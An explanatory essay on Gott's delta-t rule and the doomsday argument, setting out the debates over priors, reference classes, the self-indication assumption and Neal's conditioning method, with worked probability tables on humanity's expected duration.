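To find out whether Gott believed his own probabilities, Caves offered him a bet. In late 1999 he asked everyone in his physics department about their dogs and had a list of 24, with their dates of birth, notarised. Six were more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had a 50% chance of reaching twice its age. Caves bet $1,000 on each of the six that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. If the rule was right, Gott could expect to win $3,000, with an 11% chance of losing money.

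Gott refused. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying "I don't do bets" and predicting that his 95% formula would do well once all 24 dogs had died. He rejected these particular bets because Caves had picked the oldest dogs, which are special by definition, whereas the rule applies to a dog chosen at random or to the whole list. Caves answered that Gott had conceded the main point. In 2008 Caves contacted the owners again, and all six dogs had died in time for him to have won every bet.

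Gott's reason is a good one, but it restricts the rule to a dog chosen without regard to its age, the case where the mathematics guarantees success. Yet his forecasts for the Wall, the journal Nature and the human species each concerned one particular thing whose age he knew. We can tell that a twelve-year-old dog is old because we know how long dogs live. To use the rule for humanity, Gott needs a reason to think that we can't similarly judge whether our species is old from knowing that it has existed for 200,000 years.

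### Buch's prior and a park full of geysers

Gott defends the rule as an expression of ignorance, but a dispute over how to express ignorance began soon after his paper came out. In a 1994 letter to Nature, Buch put the argument into Bayesian form. If the total duration T has a prior w(T), and the present age is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, then Bayes's theorem gives a posterior proportional to w(T)/T. This matches Gott's rule only if w(T) is proportional to 1/T. That prior, which statisticians call the Jeffreys prior, gives the same weight to durations of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years, and so on without end. These weights add up to infinity, but probabilities must add up to one, so Buch concluded that the rule was unreasonable.

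Gott replied that the infinity is harmless because the probabilities add up properly once you take the age into account. He also called this the right "vague" prior for anyone who doesn't know how long a thing is likely to last. Caves agrees about the infinity but objects that Buch's version leaves out step 2, in which finding the thing in progress favours long durations. If you restore that factor and keep the Jeffreys prior, the posterior is proportional to 1/T, which still adds up to infinity, so you get no forecast.

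Gott replied by returning to the tram example. Large towns have more inhabitants than small ones, so your home town is probably larger than a town picked at random, just as something you find in progress probably lasts longer than average. He grants that someone with statistics on town sizes should allow for this. But he argues that if you know nothing about the sizes of towns, you know nothing about the sizes of home towns either, and can apply the Jeffreys prior to them directly.

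Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the same move. They argue that Gott's prior can describe the things that exist now rather than everything that ever exists, and that rationality doesn't dictate which of these you should be ignorant about. Both sides do the same calculation, since a prior of 1/T² for all durations becomes 1/T after the weighting in step 2, but they disagree about whether anyone is ever entitled to that much ignorance.

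Monton and Kierland argue that you can predict how long something will last from its age alone. They imagine a park full of geysers on another planet, where you know nothing about how long geysers spout. Clocks show that one geyser started ten minutes ago and another ten years ago. If the younger one stopped while you were watching, you would not be surprised, but if the older one did, you would be amazed at your luck. They conclude that you should expect the older geyser to last longer. The philosopher Elliott Sober would refuse to make any prediction here, because he thinks only evidence can show how age is related to future lifetime. Monton and Kierland admit that his position is consistent, but find it hard to maintain in this case.

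Their defence is more modest than Gott's claims. They think his formula is right only for someone whose forecast would have the same numbers whether the age was in minutes or years. What we know about a thing usually breaks this symmetry. Nobody should expect a couple married for a minute to have even odds of parting within the next minute, and the Sun's lifetime limits how long anything on Earth can last. In many such cases a greater age still suggests a longer future, but the size of the effect depends on the prior. For adult humans, a greater age suggests a shorter future. This position is much closer to Caves's than the tone of the debate suggests, since he too concludes that Gott's rule is the best bet when you can't identify any time scale.

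### Which clock to start

Even someone who knows of no relevant time scale has to choose what to measure the age of before applying Gott's rule. For humanity there are many candidates, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one.

| What the rule is applied to | Age in 2026 | Chance of 200 more years | 95% limits for the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species | 200,000 years | 99.9% | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |
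| Farming | About 12,000 years | 98% | 310 to 470,000 years |
| Writing | About 5,000 years | 96% | 130 to 195,000 years |
| Steam-powered industry | About 250 years | 56% | 6 to 9,800 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 years | 29% | 2 to 3,200 years |
| Human spaceflight | 65 years | 25% | 2 to 2,500 years |

Humanity seems almost certain to survive the next two centuries, and the nuclear age seems likely to end in that time. Both forecasts can be right because the nuclear age could end without a war, if governments dismantled the weapons or replaced them with something else. The 29% chance that the nuclear age lasts another two centuries is therefore civilisation's chance of survival only if nothing but a war could rid the world of the bomb. Even on that pessimistic assumption, it is about sixteen times the chance that Gross's 2% annual risk gives for the same period.

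In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson gives an example in which the choice of clock leads to a contradiction. Suppose one play has been running for 100 weeks and another for 10. By Gott's rule, the newer play has a 50% chance of lasting another 10 weeks. The two plays have been running together for 10 weeks, so the rule also gives a 50% chance that both will last another 10. These chances can be equal only if the older play is certain to survive whenever the newer one does, but the rule gives the older play by itself only a 91% chance of lasting that long. Weatherson calls the result absurd.

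Some of his readers replied that the rule doesn't apply to the pair, because if the plays are independent, the chance that both survive is the product of their individual chances, about 45%. They are right, but this means you can't assume complete ignorance about everything at once, because using the 1/T² prior for each play commits you to a different prior for the pair. Likewise, anyone who applies the rule to the species, to industry and to nuclear weapons has to check that the three forecasts are consistent, and the ages of the three don't show how they are connected.

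A sensible way to choose a clock, though it goes beyond Gott's premises, is to start it when the danger in question appeared, because a record of survival is evidence only about the dangers present while it was building up. The pyramids are by far the oldest of the Seven Wonders and the only one still standing. As Monton and Kierland point out, the best explanation of a long past like theirs is some durable feature, such as sturdy construction, and that feature should go on working. Humanity's 200,000 years are good evidence that it can cope with ice ages, volcanoes and the older diseases, but the relevant record for nuclear weapons is only 81 years long. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes from The New York Times, Monton applied the rule to technology instead of the species. He concluded that, in the absence of other evidence, technology probably won't last very long, but added that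 people can do things to change that.

### Does humanity have a time scale?

Gott recommends his rule for humanity because nobody has statistics on other intelligent species. He does have statistics on mammal species, which last about 2 million years on average. If our species faces the typical mammal's constant hazard rate, it has a 95% chance of lasting another 50,000 to 7.4 million years. Gott finds the similarity to his own limits sobering. The upper limits nearly agree, but the chance of surviving another million years is 61% at the mammal's hazard rate and 17% by Gott's rule.

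Gott's critics think he should use this kind of information. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), imagines a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and already has the explosives in the truck. The terrorist would be foolish to predict the monument's future from its age. Gott could reply that the rule is only for people without such knowledge, but Bostrom argues that then nobody can use it for humanity, because we know a lot about humanity. Caves likewise thinks that our survival will probably depend on what we do from now on.

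Estimates of humanity's time scale differ widely, as a defender of the rule could fairly point out, and knowing a lot about humanity does not settle the question. But even rough knowledge changes the result. If the median expert's yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe, about 0.24%, stayed constant, the chance of one within 200 years would be 38%. Gott's rule gives a 71% chance that the nuclear age will end in that time by any route. The experts may be wrong, but they have considered crises, arsenals and safeguards, which the rule leaves out. The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only a thing's age, but anyone who worries about human extinction knows more than that.

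The premise that our moment is ordinary is also harder to accept for the species than for a tourist's visit to Berlin. The nuclear age is about one part in 2,500 of the species' history, so a date picked at random from that history would almost certainly miss it. Gott answers that most people live in centuries when the population is high, which are also the centuries when people make the most discoveries, so it is not surprising to find yourself in one. But this answer treats you as a random person, while his forecast for the species treats the present as a random date. Bostrom argues that because the population has grown so much, the argument has to measure time in births instead of years.

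He adds a condition that matters for Caves's second step. Gott's method works only if the period in which you could have made your observation is exactly the lifetime of the thing you observe. A tourist could have gone to Berlin before the Wall went up or after it came down, but no human can observe humanity from outside its lifetime. If humanity meets this condition, finding the species in progress may be no reason to favour long durations, and the factor of T in step 2 disappears. Nothing then cancels the 1/T in step 4, and learning our place in history makes an early end more probable than before, even for someone who started with a well-informed prior.

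## Birth order and the doomsday argument

In their doomsday argument, Carter and Leslie infer from your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, that fewer humans will ever live than you would otherwise expect. Two of the main complaints against Gott's forecast for the species don't apply to them, because they measure history in births and start from whatever a well-informed person already believes about the dangers facing humanity. Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but didn't publish it. Leslie heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler and published it in 1989. The physicist Holger Nielsen seems to have had the same idea in a 1981 work, although Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, thinks Tipler may have influenced him as well.

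### The argument step by step

1. You know your birth rank, r, at least roughly. Most writers on the argument have used 60 billion, and recent estimates are nearer 117 billion.
2. You should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group of which you treat yourself as a random member. Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption. Here the group is every human who ever lives, including those not yet born.
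3. If N humans ever live, your chance of having any particular rank from 1 to N is therefore 1/N, and your chance of having a higher rank is zero.
4. Before thinking about your rank, you have a prior P(N) for each possible total, based on ordinary evidence about wars, diseases, asteroids and other dangers.
5. Bayes's theorem combines the two. For every N that is at least r,

P(N | r) ∝ P(N) × 1/N.

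The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Your rank rules out every total below it and makes larger remaining totals less probable relative to smaller ones, just as the number on the ball made the larger urn less probable.

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Olum (2000) considers an example in which either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Because the larger total is a thousand times the smaller, learning your birth rank multiplies the odds on the smaller total by a thousand. If you initially gave the smaller total a 1% probability, its odds rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of 91%. Even the smaller total would leave another 83 billion births after the 117 billion so far, or about 640 years at the present rate.

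### How far the shift goes

The doomsday argument adjusts whatever probability of survival you start with, so two people who both accept it can still disagree completely about humanity's future.

| Prior for 200 billion | Probability after taking birth rank into account |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| One in a million | 0.1% |

Someone who began almost certain that humanity would spread through the Galaxy can accept every step of the argument and remain almost certain. The shift is also smaller when the possible totals of humans ever born are closer together. Bostrom's *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* discusses an example from two critics, Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, in which every total up to about two trillion is equally probable at first. Learning that you are the 60-billionth human then lowers the expected total from about one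 trillion to 560 billion.

Leslie raised his own estimate of the risk from 5% to 40% in his article and to about 30% in his book, a modest increase compared with Olum's example. Smith (1998), in a critical notice of the book, reports that Leslie privately explained stopping at 30% by saying that the universe might well be indeterministic. If the future is open, there is not yet any fact about how many humans will ever live, so nothing corresponds to the definite number of balls in the urn. Someone who gave the argument about a one in four chance of applying at full strength, and otherwise stayed at 5%, would also end up near 30%. Bostrom doesn't accept that indeterminism makes this difference. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, still gives humans a good chance of surviving the next five centuries.

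Korb and Oliver tried to show that the argument is absurd by applying it to a single life. They number the minutes of a person's life from the moment that person first understands the argument, and claim that someone in the first of those minutes should expect to die before finishing their article. Bostrom replies that the prior probability of dying so soon is tiny, so the person still shouldn't expect it after the argument's shift. That is true, but the shift is alarmingly large. For someone with a 0.1% yearly risk of death, the chance of dying in the next half hour is about one in 17 million. If the alternative is living another fifty years, the argument would raise that chance to about 5%, which nobody should believe.

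Bostrom gives a better answer, which is that you know how long other people live, and the minutes of their lives belong in the reference class too. Once you count them, the shift towards an early death disappears. Nobody has similar data on how long other technological species last, so this answer doesn't work against the doomsday argument.

### Where the 17,100 years come from

A simpler version of the argument spread through the press in June 2026. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* starts from an estimate of 117 billion births so far. If you are equally likely to be anywhere in the line of all humans, you have a 95% chance of being outside the first 5%. If you are, the total is at most 20 times 117 billion, or 2.34 trillion. That leaves at most 2.22 trillion births to come, which would take 17,100 years at 130 million a year. Within days,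 The News International's *When will humans go extinct?* (2026) called this a new study and gave humanity a 95% chance of extinction within that time.

There was no new study. The calculation is Gott's rule with births as the clock, and it depends on a prior that neither article mentions. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, sets out the Bayesian version. With the vague 1/N prior that Gott defended against Buch, the posterior is r/N², and the probability that the total is at most x is

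∫ from r to x of (r/N²) dN = 1 − r/x.

This is 95% when x is 20r. Leslie's version has no fixed limit, because you can use whatever prior the evidence supports. With Olum's two totals and a prior of one in a million for the smaller one, you would be 99.9% sure of 200 trillion humans, about 85 times the 20r limit.

The headline figure is also an upper limit, and the same formula gives shorter times at lower levels of confidence. At 50% confidence, the limit is 234 billion people, which humanity would reach in 900 years at 130 million births a year. A second popular account, Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, cuts a quarter from each end of the line and gives a 50% probability that the last birth will come between 295 and 2,659 years from now. Gott's estimate, even odds of another 200,000 years, is much longer because he counted the species' age in years, and births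 were far rarer for most of that time.

Turning births into years therefore requires a forecast of the birth rate for the whole of the remaining future.

| Births from now on | Time to reach 2.34 trillion |
|---|---|
| 130 million a year, rising by 1% a year | About 500 years |
| 130 million a year, constant | 17,100 years |
| 13 million a year, constant | 171,000 years |
| 10 million a year (ten billion people who each live 1,000 years) | 222,000 years |

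The link would not hold at all if fertility stayed below replacement. If the UN's projected fertility for 2100 continued, each generation would be 12% smaller than the last, and the population would die out after only about 30 billion more births, regardless of the 2.34 trillion limit.

Births could also stop, or nearly stop, without a disaster. Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, points out that the doomsday conclusion could be correct if people became immortal and stopped having children. He prefers to count observer-moments, short stretches of a person's experience, so that a long life counts for more than a short one. Bostrom adds that our descendants might change so much that they no longer belonged in the same reference class. A small total number of humans would then mean that this change comes fairly early, which would not require anyone to die.

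### Random among whom?

The calculation needs a definite group, but it is hard to say who belongs in it. The group could be all *Homo sapiens*, the whole genus *Homo* with the Neanderthals and other extinct relatives, or only people who have heard of the argument. Leslie thinks you can choose the group to suit your question. To know how many red balls an urn holds, you first have to decide whether dark pink counts as red, and then the calculation works as usual.

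Bostrom replies that two reference classes can give different answers to the same question. Suppose you are convinced that people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will exist for exactly as long as humanity does, and you give a 25% chance to extinction by 2100. You could treat yourself as a random human or as a random member of the group that knows about DNA. For illustration, suppose that surviving past 2100 would bring the total to one trillion humans, that one billion people have learned about DNA so far, and that everyone born from now on will learn about it. The probability of extinction by 2100 then rises from 25% to 72% if the reference class is all humans, and to 97% if it is the DNA group. Adjusting the prior cannot remove this difference, because both calculations use the same prior for the same event.

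Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. Their rule excludes the DNA group, since a question about the number of humans needs a class containing all of them. To show what happens with larger classes, they imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and has spent her life in a jail cell, knowing that countries exist but nothing about their populations. At first she thinks Wales and the United States equally likely to be the larger. Her own Welsh birth raises the probability for Wales to 3/4. (In real life, of course, a census would overwhelm this evidence.)

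Widening the class from those two countries to the United Kingdom and North America changes the formula, because Alice is then one of a larger group. But the Welsh share of that group is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of the British, and her birth is evidence that each is higher. What she learns about the Welsh share of the British doesn't depend on who else the class includes.

The same multiplication applies to births. If f is the fraction of the genus *Homo* that belongs to our species, and N is the total number of births in our species, the chance of being one particular member of the genus is f × 1/N. Brewer and colleagues conclude that Alice can run doomsday calculations for the species and the genus at the same time, and that both make large totals less probable.

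Their reply works if f and N are independent, but the number of extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals is fixed, so f increases the longer our species lasts. If there were 100 billion of these relatives, the penalty on the larger total in Olum's case would fall from a factor of 1,000 to 667, and a 1% prior for the smaller total would rise to 87% instead of 91%. If the class also included 200 trillion other creatures that exist whatever happens to us, the factor would fall to 2, and the 1% would rise only to 2%. Brewer and colleagues do allow for links between the quantities, but they leave the full theory of reference classes to later work. For now, their reply protects the argument against modest changes to the reference class, but not against adding a very large number of such creatures.

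Olum finds it strange that such creatures should matter. He imagines that God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, God makes ten humans, each in a room. If it lands tails, God also fills another 990 rooms with chimpanzees. You know that you are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong in your reference class, the probability of heads is 99%, since on tails you would most likely have been a chimpanzee. If they don't, the probability is 50%. The probability you assign to heads therefore depends on what chimpanzees can understand, even though you know you aren't one.

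### A draw that nobody made

Nobody picked you from a list of all humans the way someone draws a ball from an urn. In *Apocalypse not just now*, in the London Review of Books, Mark Greenberg called the doomsday argument a case study in "probabilistic illusion". He objects, among other things, that we are necessarily alive when we think about our place in history, so people who are not alive now were never in the pool. Bostrom replies that you can be wrong about what time it is. Someone who wakes from a long coma may have to assign probabilities to several possible dates.

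The defenders say that equal probabilities can express a symmetry in what you know, without any physical draw. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant guessing which of three doors hides a prize rightly gives each door one chance in three, even if the producers chose the door for a reason. Brewer and colleagues imagine a professor writing a program that will analyse the memories of whoever uses it. If the universe contains N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will be the user, and so gives each a probability of 1/N.

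This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody picked you at random, but it requires a reasoner who doesn't know your birth rank. Bostrom says a defender of the doomsday argument would need a situation in which you have all your present evidence about the dangers to humanity but don't know your birth rank. He tries to construct one using alien species, but it fails because you would still know your rank among humans. It's hard to see how anyone could do better, since you can't know about nuclear arsenals, engineered diseases and a population of eight billion without knowing roughly when you live. Leslie's 5% was an estimate by someone who knew the date. Given that knowledge, a rank of around 60 billion was nearly certain whether humanity had a short future or a long one, so the factor of 1/N disappears.

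The professor doesn't know the date, so can use the factor. But the professor's prior must then be one that someone outside history could hold, and it's far from clear that 5% qualifies. Bostrom calls this a loose end that people unconvinced by the argument may reasonably hold against it. It seems more serious than that, because the informed prior was the Carter–Leslie version's main advantage over Gott's.

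### Ignorance and equal probabilities

The popular calculation assumes that every birth rank is equally probable for a given total number of humans, and that every tenfold range of totals is equally probable. Symmetry between observers gives some support to the first assumption. The second is supposed to reflect having no idea how many humans there will be.

According to Benétreau-Dupin, the philosopher John Norton has argued that a uniform distribution can't express this kind of ignorance, because it commits you to definite claims. If you spread your probability evenly over all totals up to a trillion, you must think a total between 300 and 600 billion is exactly three times as probable as one between 600 and 700 billion, which someone with no idea of the total would have no reason to believe. A representation of ignorance also shouldn't depend on how you describe the possibilities. Suppose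 the total could be anything from 117 billion to a billion billion. The probability of more than 100 million billion humans is 90% if you spread your probability evenly over the totals, but about 14% if you give each tenfold range equal probability.

Gott could get a forecast without assuming that our position is ordinary. Benétreau-Dupin shows that the formula still gives a 95% limit, though a different one, if you assume that people like us come very early in history. He therefore blames the prior, and proposes to represent ignorance by a set of priors that disagree with each other. You update each one by Bayes's theorem and accept only the conclusions they all share. His set contains priors that fall as 1/N^γ, for γ above 1. He concludes that the 95% limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so the set gives no prediction.

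His own formula gives a different 95% limit, r × 20^(1/γ), for a prior of 1/N^γ. This is 4.5 times your rank when γ is 2, and it rises towards 20 times your rank as γ falls to 1. The limit is therefore at most 2.34 trillion humans for every prior in the set. But his more general description of the allowed priors also includes curves that stay almost flat up to some very large total and then fall. If the prior is flat up to a billion billion humans, the 95% limit is about 450 million billion. Making the flat part longer raises the limit as far as you like, so the 17,100-year limit no longer follows.

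Even then, multiplying by 1/N shifts every prior in the wider set towards smaller totals. A person with imprecise probabilities who accepts the self-sampling assumption can still conclude that humanity's total is probably smaller than it seemed, but can't say how small. Benétreau-Dupin criticizes Gott's version, and Leslie can answer that we aren't ignorant about the dangers. That answer is good for the next few centuries, where evidence about weapons and diseases is relevant, but much weaker for the choice between a trillion humans and a billion billion, since nobody has evidence about that.

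### People who lived too early

The argument would have badly misled early humans. If one of the first billion people had multiplied their rank by 20, they would have predicted at most 20 billion humans in total, fewer than a fifth of the number born so far. Bostrom answers that a good method can still mislead a few people. If everybody who ever lives guesses that they aren't in the first tenth of humanity, 90% of them will be right.

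Korb and Oliver tested the doomsday argument on an imaginary population that dies out after 1,000 people. If each person predicts that the total will be at most twice their birth rank, 501 are right and 499 are wrong, which Korb and Oliver call a lousy track record. But a prediction that is meant to be right half the time should be wrong half the time. If each person instead predicts a total of at most three times their birth rank, 667 are right.

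These success rates count everyone in a finished history, though, and the mistakes all fall on the lowest numbers, as they did with the urns. If humanity goes on to number 200 trillion, everyone up to the ten-trillionth person will be wrong about the factor of 20, including all 117 billion of us so far. How likely we are to be wrong in this way depends on how probable such a long history was to begin with. Leslie's version requires an estimate of that probability, which the popular calculation leaves out.

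Brewer and colleagues add that misleading evidence is an ordinary risk in statistics. A hundred measurements of a quantity could all come out far too high by chance, and a correct calculation would then give a wrong answer. They accept that some people will be misled in this way. Someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about the world's countries would see a 3/4 chance that Monaco had more people than the United States. The last survivor of a global catastrophe, counting backwards from the end, would have some reason to think that few people had ever lived. In practice, that survivor would know a great deal about the past, and this knowledge would easily outweigh a factor of 1/N.

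The statistician Radford Neal thinks such peculiar inferences count against the 1/N factor. He would use a person's birth rank only to rule out totals smaller than that rank, leaving the relative odds of the remaining totals unchanged. Brewer and colleagues' formula differs from his only by the 1/N factor, and whether to include it depends on whether your existence is already evidence about how many people there will be.

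## Whether one's own existence favours a long future

The most widely accepted reply to the doomsday argument keeps the 1/N factor and adds another factor that cancels it. You know that you exist, and a world with a thousand times more people had a thousand times more chances to include you. The self-indication assumption is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. The philosopher Dennis Dieks first used this idea against the doomsday argument in 1992, and in 1994 Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed that the cancellation is exact.

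### The cancellation, step by step

Olum applies the rule to his case of either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans. Let P(a) be the prior for hypothesis a and N(a) the number of people on that hypothesis. Taking your existence into account gives

P(a | you exist) ∝ N(a) × P(a).

Learning your birth rank then brings in the doomsday argument's factor of 1/N(a):

P(a | your rank) ∝ 1/N(a) × N(a) × P(a) = P(a).

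With a prior of 1% for the smaller total, the odds change as follows:

| Evidence so far | Odds on 200 billion against 200 trillion | Probability of 200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence about dangers | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| You exist | 1 to 99,000 | 0.001% |
| You know your birth rank | 1 to 99 | 1% |

If you count your existence as evidence for a larger total population, your birth rank only rules out totals smaller than itself, and the chance of an early end remains whatever you estimated from studying wars, diseases and asteroids. Without that step, the chance is the doomsday argument's 91%.

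### Ten rooms or a thousand

Whether to take the middle step depends on how you treat people who might have existed but don't. Olum's main test is a version of his coin toss with humans only. God makes ten people if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom think you should have given heads a probability of 1/2 before seeing the number. A number that low is a hundred times as likely if the coin landed heads, so you should now be 99% sure of heads. Olum thinks you should have begun 99% sure of tails, because a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be wrong. Seeing the room number then brings you back to 1/2.

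He next replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. She tosses the coin and picks ten volunteers at random if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Everyone agrees that being picked is evidence for tails, and that a low room number cancels it. But if she had promised you a place in advance, whichever way the coin fell, being there would not be evidence for either outcome, and a low number would leave you 99% sure of heads. The doomsday argument therefore works only if your existence is like a promised place. Olum objects that the experimenter can promise places to at most ten people, because only ten places exist if the coin lands heads. Yet all thousand people in a tails world would have the same reason to think that their existence was guaranteed.

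He also finds an odd jump in the view of Leslie and Bostrom. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces fewer. Before anyone looks at a room number, their probability of heads is 1/2, even if heads produces only one person. If heads produces nobody, the probability drops to zero, because you would not be there to ask. Under the self-indication assumption, it falls smoothly as the number of people produced by heads shrinks. These are good arguments, but the comparison with volunteers has a weakness, because volunteers who aren't picked still exist, and there was no pool of people waiting to be created.

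### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom imagines physicists in 2100 who have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates they find equally plausible. One implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. A simple experiment would decide between them. A presumptuous philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because the self-indication assumption already makes the more populous theory a trillion times more probable.

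Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories start out equally probable. If a single agreed theory described many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, you would expect to live in a large one, and he sees no reason to treat two rival theories differently. But he suggests that the theories may not start out equally probable. You would probably refuse to give a stranger a dollar today for a promise of ten dollars tomorrow, and you would still refuse if the stranger promised ten million. Your confidence in the promise must therefore fall at least as fast as the sum grows. Perhaps a theory should likewise start with a lower probability the larger the universe it proposes, which would cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion.

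Bostrom and Ćirković reply in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that scientists who prefer simple theories want few independent assumptions, and don't mind large amounts of matter. Most cosmologists are quite willing to believe in an infinite universe. The paper then changes the thought experiment so that both theories agree on the size of the cosmos, but in one of them observers are packed a trillion times more densely. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 on the crowded theory, and loses when an experiment supports the other one. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but the philosopher still gives the theory it supported a probability of only one in a million, and bets again.

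The story is persuasive partly because of the ending its inventors chose. If each theory were true in its own universe, a trillion philosophers would win this bet for every one who lost.

Infinite universes are a harder problem for Olum. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković points out that the rule makes a universe with infinitely many observers infinitely more probable than any finite one, which rules out finite cosmologies before any observations are made. He isn't persuaded by the example of the stranger either, and says he would happily hand over the dollar if nothing else about the offer looked suspicious.

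### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives up both the self-sampling and the self-indication assumptions. He starts from the general statistical principle that you should use all the evidence you have. Including irrelevant evidence, such as your kindergarten teacher's name when predicting the weather, does no harm, so when it is unclear what matters, you should include all your memories. You then ask how probable it is, on each hypothesis, that someone with exactly those memories exists. The method is "non-indexical" because it leaves out the fact that this person is you.

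Neal illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally probable at first. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you use only the fact that some subject recorded this sequence, the probability of twenty subjects rises from 5% to about 7%. But you also know that the subject had your age, hair colour and opinion of rice pudding. The chance that a given subject matches all of this is a tiny number ε, so the chance that one of n subjects does is almost exactly nε. The probability of n subjects then becomes n/210, which is 9.5% for twenty subjects and 0.5% for one. You would get the same answer by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

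The doomsday argument fails under this method. Your memories include roughly when you live, so a person with your memories can exist only if humanity reaches your birth rank, r. Births after yours don't affect the chance that you exist. So the probabilities of all totals of at least r stay in proportion to their priors, and Olum's 1% remains 1%. The method also doesn't require choosing a reference class, which Neal counts as a major advantage. He thinks deciding whether apes or computer-enhanced descendants belong in the class is an ethical judgement, if it is anything, and so shouldn't affect anyone's beliefs about extinction.

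The method still favours universes with more observers, because they are more likely to contain someone with your memories. This preference stops growing once a universe is so large that such a person almost certainly exists. Neal estimates that there are at least 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of human memories, while the observable universe could hold perhaps 10^42 observers on generous assumptions. Your memories are therefore almost certainly unique in a universe of any ordinary size. In an infinite universe, someone has them on nearly every hypothesis, so the method can't be used to distinguish between the hypotheses.

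### Where the two kinds of conditioning part

Brewer and colleagues took their method, full indexical conditioning, directly from Neal's, but they multiply the probability that their imagined reasoner Alice exists, with all her memories, by the probability that she is the one "selected" from everyone who exists. For a total of N humans, with N at least equal to Alice's birth rank,

Neal: P(evidence | N) = ε

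Brewer and colleagues: P(evidence | N) = ε × 1/N.

Alice's existence adds no factor of N in either formula, because only one place in history fits her memories. If her description left out her rank, she could appear in N places, but learning the rank would divide by N again, and the 1/N for selection would remain.

Brewer and colleagues compare their method to a computer simulation of a universe that prints the details of one randomly chosen inhabitant, however many there are. Neal's method is more like searching the whole simulation for a particular person, who is more likely to be found if there are more inhabitants. The disagreement is entirely about whether you should compare yourself to the person whose details are printed or to the person being searched for.

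The two methods give very different estimates of how common life is. Suppose Alice, still in her jail cell, gives equal prior weight to every tenfold range of the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. By Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one such planet in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues think this repeats the presumptuous philosopher's mistake. By their method, she learns only that observers are common enough for the universe to have had a fair chance of containing any.

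*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) supports the selection view with an example from the British lottery. Suppose all you know about the lottery's history is that 6, 17, 24, 29, 33 and 36 once came up together. If someone picked those numbers from past results, the fact that they came up is no evidence about how many draws there have been. If you had chosen them in advance and then learned that they had come up, that would be evidence of many draws. Simpson thinks your memories are like numbers picked from past results, whereas Neal's method requires them to be like numbers chosen in advance.

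Neal replies that treating "I was selected" as extra evidence seems to require each person to have a unique essence, beyond their memories, that they somehow know to be theirs. If such essences exist, a more populous world is more likely to contain yours, which brings back the self-indication assumption. But the professor imagined by Brewer and colleagues gives each observer a probability of 1/N without any essences.

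| Rule | Probability of 200 billion humans, from a prior of 1% | Odds on the more populous cosmology, starting even |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 91% | Even |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | 1% | A trillion to one |
| Neal | 1% | A trillion to one |
| Brewer and colleagues | 91% | Even |

None of these rules avoids both the doomsday shift and the philosopher's certainty.

### Adding other civilisations

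The 91% figure from self-sampling alone depends on humans being the only observers. If the universe contains many civilisations, most observers live in the long-lived ones, so before knowing your birth rank you would expect to be in one of those. Learning that you were born early cancels this expectation, and the chance that your own civilisation will last is then the fraction of civilisations that last. This is the same cancellation as before, except that it counts only people who actually exist.

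The pessimism comes back because nobody knows that fraction. Call it f, and suppose that a long-lived civilisation has R times as many members as a short-lived one. The chance that a random observer is born as early as we were is

P(early birth | f) = 1/(1 + f(R − 1)),

which is much higher if long-lived civilisations are rare. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, concluded that almost all civilisations are probably short-lived, which they called a "universal doomsday". Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, objected that the evidence should change our confidence in theories about the fraction, and Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, redid the calculation that way. It requires a prior over f, and the answer varies enormously with the choice.

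| Prior | R | Chance of lasting, before counting early birth | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threat, every survival fraction equally probable | 1 million | 50% | 7% |
| Two independent threats of this kind | 1 million | 25% | 1% |
| Three independent threats of this kind | 1 million | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| Half survive each threat; large numbers of threats very improbable | 1 billion | About 40% | 2–3% |
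| Half survive each threat; large numbers of threats less improbable | 1 billion | 40% | 0.0004% |

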